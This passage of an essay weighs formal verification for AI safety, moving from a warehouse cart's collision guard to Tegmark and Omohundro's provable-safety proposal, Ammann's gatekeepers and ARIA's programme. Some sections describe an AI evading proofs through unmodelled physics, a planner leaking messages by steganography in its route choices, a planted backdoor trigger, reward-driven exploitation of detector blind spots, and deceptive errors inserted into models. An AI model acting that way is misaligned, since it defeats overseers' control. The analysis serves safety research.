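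The probability is also an average over all images. If 2% of them show a crouching worker and the bound fails for half of those and no others, the overall failure rate is 1%. The engineers would have a valid 99% guarantee for a cart that is dangerous to anyone who crouches. They can calculate a separate bound for crouching workers, but only if they think of that group beforehand and collect enough images of it.

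The condition about the source of the images is the hardest to satisfy. It fails when the warehouse changes its lighting or issues new uniforms, and there may be no obvious sign of the failure. In Tempe, Uber's test cars had driven the route of the crash about 50,000 times. Even a bound based on all those drives would have provided little information about people pushing bicycles across the road at night, unless many had done so while the cars were passing.

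*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* proposes a guarantee with two layers. The first bounds the chance of an accident, provided that the error rates lie within certain ranges. The second is the confidence that the error rates in the deployment environment lie within those ranges. For example, if the cart's detector misses 6 people in 3,000 test encounters, the engineers can be 95% confident that the true rate is between about 0.07% and 0.44%. A verifier then calculates the highest chance of an accident for any rate in that range. At the upper end, the detector would miss about four people a day in a warehouse with 1,000 encounters a day.

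Reporting the result in parts is more honest than giving a single probability, and the engineers can repeat the second part at each new site. The result still depends on the trial encounters being typical of later ones.

### Proven guards with learned detectors

Some researchers combine a proof about control with a detector that nobody has proved correct. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), by Nathan Fulton and André Platzer, describes an agent that learns by trial and error. A monitor checks whether the agent's observations fit a verified model, and while they do, the agent may choose only actions that the proof permits.

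*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) extended this idea to agents that learn from images. A detector first extracts the positions of the objects that matter for safety. The proven constraint then uses those positions to rule out unsafe actions, and the learning agent can use the whole image to choose among the rest. In the cart example, the route planner can learn from raw video, and only the guard needs the gap.

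Under this arrangement, the detector only has to find people and estimate how far away they are, not understand the warehouse. Since the proof covers everything after that step, engineers can concentrate their tests on the detector.

A monitor can catch some of the detector's errors. If the reported gap falls from 1.8 m to 1.1 m in 0.1 s, something is wrong, because the cart and a walking person can close at most 0.355 m in that time. The cart should then brake. But if the detector misses a worker in every image, its reports are consistent and the monitor can't detect the error.

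Learning can make this worse. Suppose the planner earns a reward for fast deliveries, and the detector often misses people in one badly lit aisle. The cart brakes less there, so the planner may learn to prefer that aisle. If it does, the error rate the engineers measured beforehand will be too low, and they should measure it again with the trained planner in control.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) replaces the yes-or-no test with the probability that an action is safe, so the shield can take an uncertain detection into account. This doesn't help when the detector is confident but wrong, as it may well be about the crouching worker.

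### Models that describe what they see

Carmakers and researchers are now exploring *vision-language models*, which answer questions about an image in words. Such a model could recognise a situation like "a woman is pushing a bicycle across the road", which a detector with three or four fixed labels cannot express. This ability might have been useful in Tempe.

These models also sometimes describe things that aren't there. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (2026) treats these hallucinations as a potential threat to vehicle safety and presents a repeatable way to measure them. Engineers can use the results to compare models and decide which, if any, to deploy. The method counts errors in tests before deployment and doesn't prove that a model will make no errors on the road.

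A proof about a vision-language model would be much harder to obtain than one about an ordinary detector. The vision transformers in VNN-COMP have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, while vision-language models commonly have billions. A verifier that could handle a network of that size would still need a specification, and there is no formula over pixels for "the description is accurate". For the cart, a vision-language model is probably best used to suggest extra reasons to brake, since wrongly reporting a person would delay the cart by a few seconds. The model should not be able to overrule a detector that has found a person.

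### Saying which part is proved

The cart's designers can avoid much of the confusion by listing each claim on which its safety depends, along with the evidence for it.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| At 2 m/s, the cart can safely accelerate for 0.1 s if the true gap is more than 1.694 m | Proved, in the environment model |
| If the software overestimates the gap by at most 0.3 m, a reported gap of more than 1.994 m is enough | Proved |
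| The software overestimates the gap by at most 0.3 m | Measured on test images |
| The software detects every person within 1.7 m | Measured in trial encounters |
| People walk at no more than 1.5 m/s, and the brakes deliver at least 4 m/s² | Measured in the warehouse |

The list shows what the engineers have to redo when something changes. If the supplier updates the camera software, the engineers have to repeat the tests behind the third and fourth claims, but both proofs remain valid. They also have to repeat those tests if the warehouse installs new lights, even though the software hasn't changed.

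The detector misses 0.2% of people, which puts everyone in the warehouse at risk, and another proof about the guard would not reduce that risk. The designers could reduce it by improving the detector, lowering the cart's speed, or fencing off the aisle so that safety depends on a gate switch instead of a camera.

Whatever they choose, they should state the theorem with its condition ("if the software detects the person and overestimates the gap by at most 0.3 m") rather than describe the cart as "proved safe". Next to the theorem, they should report how often that condition failed in the trials.

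## Whether required proofs could make general-purpose AI safe

The cart's designers can list the claims its safety depends on because the cart does only one job. Nobody could write such a list for a general-purpose AI system, which might write software one minute and advise a patient the next. Tegmark and Omohundro nevertheless call provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

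### The argument

Their argument has five steps:

1. No intelligence, however great, can do what is provably impossible.
2. If a system has no proof of safety, there is some way to make it cause harm, and a powerful AI system may well find it.
3. Proofs are cheap to check, and the checker doesn't need to trust whoever wrote them.
4. AI will soon find the proofs and write the programs they are about.
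5. Powerful hardware should therefore run only code that comes with a proof of compliance.

The first step holds only for the machine that the proof describes. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack in which someone hides a tiny capacitor in a chip. A rarely used instruction charges the capacitor, which eventually opens a back door. A proof about the chip's logical design is still valid, because that design contains no capacitor. This is the map-and-territory objection again, and it gets more serious as AI improves. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* limits the method to AI systems that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. A system that knew of an effect missing from the environment model could use it to get around the proof. So Ammann claims less than Tegmark and Omohundro, who expect proofs to hold however intelligent the system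 is.

For the second step, Tegmark and Omohundro rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which is separate from his incompleteness theorems. Under this theorem, a statement has a proof if it is true in every model of the axioms. Since a computer has finitely many states, they conclude that there must be a way to violate any safety property that has no proof. In principle this is right, because a search through all the states would either find a violation or amount to a proof. But the proof may be too long for anyone to find, and a violation may also be too hard to find. Suppose a random 128-bit password protects a computer. The statement "Nobody gets in without being told the password" is false, because someone could guess it. But an attacker trying a billion billion passwords a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. A missing proof is therefore a reason for suspicion,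 especially if the attacker is very capable, but it doesn't show that anyone can break the system in practice.

The third step needs a sound checker. Tegmark and Omohundro write that even the most powerful AGI can't fake safety by proving an incorrect theorem, but in July 2026 Lean's kernel accepted a false proof that a person had produced with AI assistance. An unsound checker is probably the easiest weakness to fix, since checkers are small and people can prove them correct.

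### Provable contracts

A *provable contract* is a rule that secure hardware enforces by checking, before a physical action, that the action complies with a formal specification. The idea extends smart contracts, which are programs that carry out transactions on a blockchain when certain conditions hold. For example, a chip in the cart's motor could block the current unless the controller's code came with a valid proof, even if the warehouse's managers wanted the cart to move.

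Tegmark and Omohundro want contracts like this in the chips that run AI, the factories that make those chips, DNA synthesisers and military drones. They consider a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, pays a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. A contract could stop the group at each stage, so the plan would fail even if one contract had a gap. *Meta-contracts* would control changes to other contracts, for example by specifying a voting procedure. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this system to drug approval, except that the hardware would enforce the rules automatically.

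Their 2023 proposal includes a biochemical design program that produces only designs that are provably safe for humans. In a comment on Ammann's essay, Omohundro describes a more modest scheme for the DNA synthesiser, in which a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences and the proof would show only that the machine can't make any others. Engineers could plausibly build this, but people would have to decide which sequences are safe, and a researcher with a new sequence would have to wait for the board to approve it.

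The chips also need protection from people who can open them. The chips could erase their cryptographic keys when they detect tampering, and Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that some devices should also destroy dangerous materials. They acknowledge that an attacker could then trigger these defences to disable a machine.

### Programs instead of networks

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks, a view they call controversial. They argue that networks are powerful because of how they learn. Small changes to a network's parameters change its output smoothly, so training can improve it step by step, whereas a search through possible programs can't be guided this way. They argue that this advantage no longer matters once training is over, so people could extract what the network has learned, write it as an ordinary program with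 a proof, and run that program instead.

An AI model could write the program directly. Or a second AI system could study the trained network using *mechanistic interpretability*, research into how networks compute their answers, and translate what it finds into code. Tegmark and Omohundro see no reason to expect the program to perform worse than the network.

But readable code still needs a specification. If someone turned the cart's detector into a program that recognised people exactly as well as the network did, the program would still mistake the crouching worker for a box, and there would still be no formula for "person" to verify it against. The translation helps much more with tasks such as route planning, where people can say exactly what counts as a correct answer.

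One objection Zac Hatfield-Dodds raises in *Formal Verification is Overrated* is that nobody can reason formally about a large model's weights, the numbers set during training. Ammann and Omohundro largely agree, but reply that a gatekeeper can check what the model proposes without analysing the model itself. Their method therefore doesn't require replacing neural networks, but it is limited to proposals that a gatekeeper can judge.

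### Why testing is not enough

Tegmark and Omohundro consider safety tests necessary but not sufficient. Dalrymple and colleagues agree, because testers can't cover every input or future environment and so can't put a firm limit on the remaining risk.

The problem is worse when an adversary is looking for the failure. Suppose somebody has tampered with a model so that it misbehaves only when a message contains a particular string of 20 letters. Random testing will almost certainly miss the string, because there are about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities, but the person who planted it can trigger the misbehavior with one message. Ammann wants developers of AI above some capability level to show that it is safe, as makers of aircraft and nuclear power plants must.

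This is a good argument that tests can't guarantee safety, but it doesn't show that proofs can. If nobody can specify what counts as harmless advice, a chatbot's developers can't get a guarantee from either method. They have to accept some risk, restrict the chatbot or not release it.

In a comment on Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates switch between two positions. They talk about closed, well-understood domains when discussing feasibility, but say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when discussing importance. He adds that these claims often come from different people. The complaint is a fair criticism of the claim that proofs can control any AGI, but not of Ammann, who says the method won't address every risk.

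### How long a guarantee lasts

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that guarantees about the physical world will hold for short periods at best. Ammann agrees that nobody knows how far ahead people will be able to verify an AI system's behaviour, but thinks short guarantees can still be very useful. Operators could run a system for a fixed period, then shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless they had a new proof. In one design she describes, the gatekeeper checks only a couple of steps ahead, to confirm that a simpler backup controller could still return the system to safety.

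The cart's guard already works this way, so its 0.1 s guarantees together cover a drive of any length. But this requires a safe state to return to. If an AI system emails someone instructions for making a toxin, a backup controller cannot undo the disclosure. A gatekeeper would have to predict, before the email went out, what its readers might do over the following months, a kind of long-range prediction that Dickson doubts anyone can make. Ammann's reply works well for machines that can stop safely, but much less well for systems whose main product is information.

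### Harm through permitted outputs

Suppose the cart's AI planner can display messages to workers on a screen. A message that persuades someone to disable the switch on the aisle gate doesn't violate passive safety, because that specification doesn't cover messages.

Even if the designers removed the screen, the planner could communicate through its choice of routes. If 1,024 routes meet the specification, each choice can convey 10 bits of information, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Over 100 deliveries, the planner could send 1,000 bits, enough for about 125 characters of text. The recipient could be an accomplice or another AI system. Hiding messages in ordinary-looking output like this is called *steganography*.

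Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique as well as correct. For example, the specification could demand the shortest safe route and settle ties by aisle number. The planner could then give only the one correct answer or decline, so each request would reveal at most one bit. Where this is too strict, designers could limit the number of bits instead. A commenter points out that the time or energy the AI uses could also carry information, so designers would have to control those too.

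For route planning this is a good solution, and it has few drawbacks. It is much less useful for an assistant, since people often ask one for help because they can't specify the answer in advance. Another commenter, who had done part of a PhD in program synthesis, asked what fraction of economically valuable work such restricted systems could do. No one in the discussion gave an estimate.

### Cost and competition

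Tegmark and Omohundro put the world's economic output in 2023 at $105 trillion and ask whether human survival is worth spending $1 trillion, or even $50 trillion. This is a good reason for humanity as a whole to pay, but a company may still refuse if its rivals can sell unproven systems more cheaply. They therefore propose making the checks mandatory for every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware.

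Governments would therefore have to agree on the rule and enforce it, which is easiest if dangerous AI needs huge data centres. In his comment, Omohundro warns that models small enough to run on mobile phones may be powerful enough to cause harm. Phones would then need the checks too, as would the many unprotected devices people already own.

Ammann expects costs to fall because developers can reuse an environment model and a specification for many AI systems. That seems right for a processor or a power grid, but a model of one warehouse may not fit the next. Proofs can also slow improvements. Apple has verified a cryptographic library, but its specialists have to be cautious about updates because audits take so long, according to Inc. Russia.

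Hatfield-Dodds also argues that AI used only as a tool is unstable and uncompetitive. Omohundro takes this to mean that people can easily turn a powerful tool into an agent with its own goals. He replies that a tool that accepts formally stated problems and returns solutions with proofs could solve anything people want solved, and that secure infrastructure could restrain the rest. But a request for "a good marketing plan" isn't a formally stated problem. The customer has to write a specification before the tool can start, while a rival's agent can start immediately.

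### Whether AI helps in time

Dickson has doubts about AI help with modelling and specification, partly because that help will come too late if the work requires a superintelligent system. Tegmark and Omohundro have a similar worry about replacing networks with code. An AI system may need to be an AGI before it can turn its own knowledge into a program, which is one reason they would have a second system study the network.

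Ammann expects useful help much earlier, from assistants that propose parts of a model and look for cases where it gives surprising results. She still wants people to audit the models, because a mistaken or deceptive AI could put errors into them. This is sensible, but it means modelling can go no faster than people can read and understand the models.

So far there is more evidence of progress with proofs than with modelling. Ammann reported that the success rate on miniF2F, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year, and later systems have proved far larger theorems. There has been some progress with modelling too. DeepMind's agents drafted definitions of a processor and of parts of Linux for the Signal proof. This is hard because, as ARIA notes, the rules for a processor's instructions typically exist only in prose documents that are hundreds of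 pages long and contain ambiguities. A warehouse worker has no such documentation, so an AI assistant modelling one would have to start from observations, and nobody could look up whether its model was right.

### Whether others can trust the certificate

Even if a proof is valid, a buyer or regulator has to know that it describes the actual machine. Dickson points out that a physical circuit might contain manufacturing defects or back doors that the proof doesn't cover. Ammann replies that cryptographic authentication can tie a proof to a particular system, but agrees that people must also be able to trust the hardware. The warehouse could easily confirm that the cart runs the same code that the contractor verified, but this check wouldn't reveal a worn brake pad.

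ARIA still listed this as an open problem in May 2026, along with how to share proofs without revealing secrets. Solving it would let two AI companies, or two countries, that don't trust each other confirm that a training run stayed below an agreed amount of computation without showing each other the rest of their work. Ammann argues that test results are much harder to use for this, because each side would have to reveal more.

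### The Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA, the British research agency, has put £59 million into its Safeguarded AI programme. The original 2024 plan had a political aim as well as a technical one. ARIA hoped to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper.

The plan had three parts: tools for modelling and proof, AI systems trained to use them, and applications. In April 2025 ARIA funded nine teams to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). That year it also invited bids, due by 1 October, for a single £18 million grant to run the machine-learning research.

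ARIA never awarded the grant. Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, said in an ARIA interview in November 2025 that he would probably have rejected every bid. He now expected many of the abilities the programme needed to appear in frontier models anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million into the tools.

ARIA then cancelled a second round of funding for physical applications. The programme had intended to demonstrate a safer way of giving people access to AI than a general-purpose chat service. That aim depended on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA says rapid progress has falsified. In its revised plan of May 2026, ARIA adds that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, now wants the programme to make society more resilient. ARIA also asks in the plan whether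 frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme was meant to make people safe even if the models didn't.

For now, ARIA is concentrating on cybersecurity, where there is good evidence that proofs help. In HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. ARIA's call for proposals sets out eight-week cycles. Teams build and verify a component for six weeks, an independent team attacks it for one week, and the last week is for reviewing the results and choosing a new target. Although the programme is devoted to proof, it relies on these attacks to find what the proofs don't cover, since a specification may be incomplete and a model of the attacker may leave out real methods.

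The call excludes phishing and other attacks that deceive people, as well as compromised suppliers and badly configured systems. ARIA cites estimates that the remaining attacks, which exploit only the behaviour of code and hardware, account for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. On those estimates, perfectly verified software would leave more than half of the cost. Much of that comes from attacks that deceive people, which are also hard for a gatekeeper to prevent.

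By December 2026 ARIA was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The programme's page lists no results from them yet. An earlier team working on medicine supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models and begun working with industrial partners. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

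Hatfield-Dodds called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair, since the paper proposing the approach was less than a year old. ARIA cancelled the second round before anyone could try the method on physical systems, so its changes of plan don't settle whether the method could work for them. The changes are much stronger evidence about politics, because the people running the best-known programme of this kind no longer expect governments and companies to agree on gatekeepers in time.

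### What the proofs of 2026 change

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro conceded that no AI system could yet verify code well enough for their plan. The best result they could cite was a system that proved 82.6% of the theorems in a Metamath test. By late 2026 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had used AI systems to verify parts of widely used software. DeepMind says extending this to large amounts of code will take further work, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*. Tegmark and Omohundro's prediction that AI would find the proofs has still held up well for software. Cost is also a weaker objection now, at least for programs that people can specify exactly.

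The advances help much less with the specification. Metz's *Cyber Defence* points out that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use an application. AI can draft specifications too, but June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that this may give developers a false sense of security. Inc. Russia reports that Will Wilson's company Antithesis spent millions of dollars on formal verification, then found more faults in the verified code with its own tests.

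Developers also haven't replaced their neural networks with proven programs. The models that write these proofs are themselves large networks, and they run on ordinary hardware that doesn't check for a proof of compliance. Tegmark and Omohundro's rule would require that hardware to block them.

The case for requiring proofs from a cryptographic library or a cart's controller is much stronger than it was in 2023. The case for requiring them from a general-purpose assistant has hardly changed, because there is still no specification of harm, no sound model of the people the assistant talks to, and no hardware that everyone agrees to lock.
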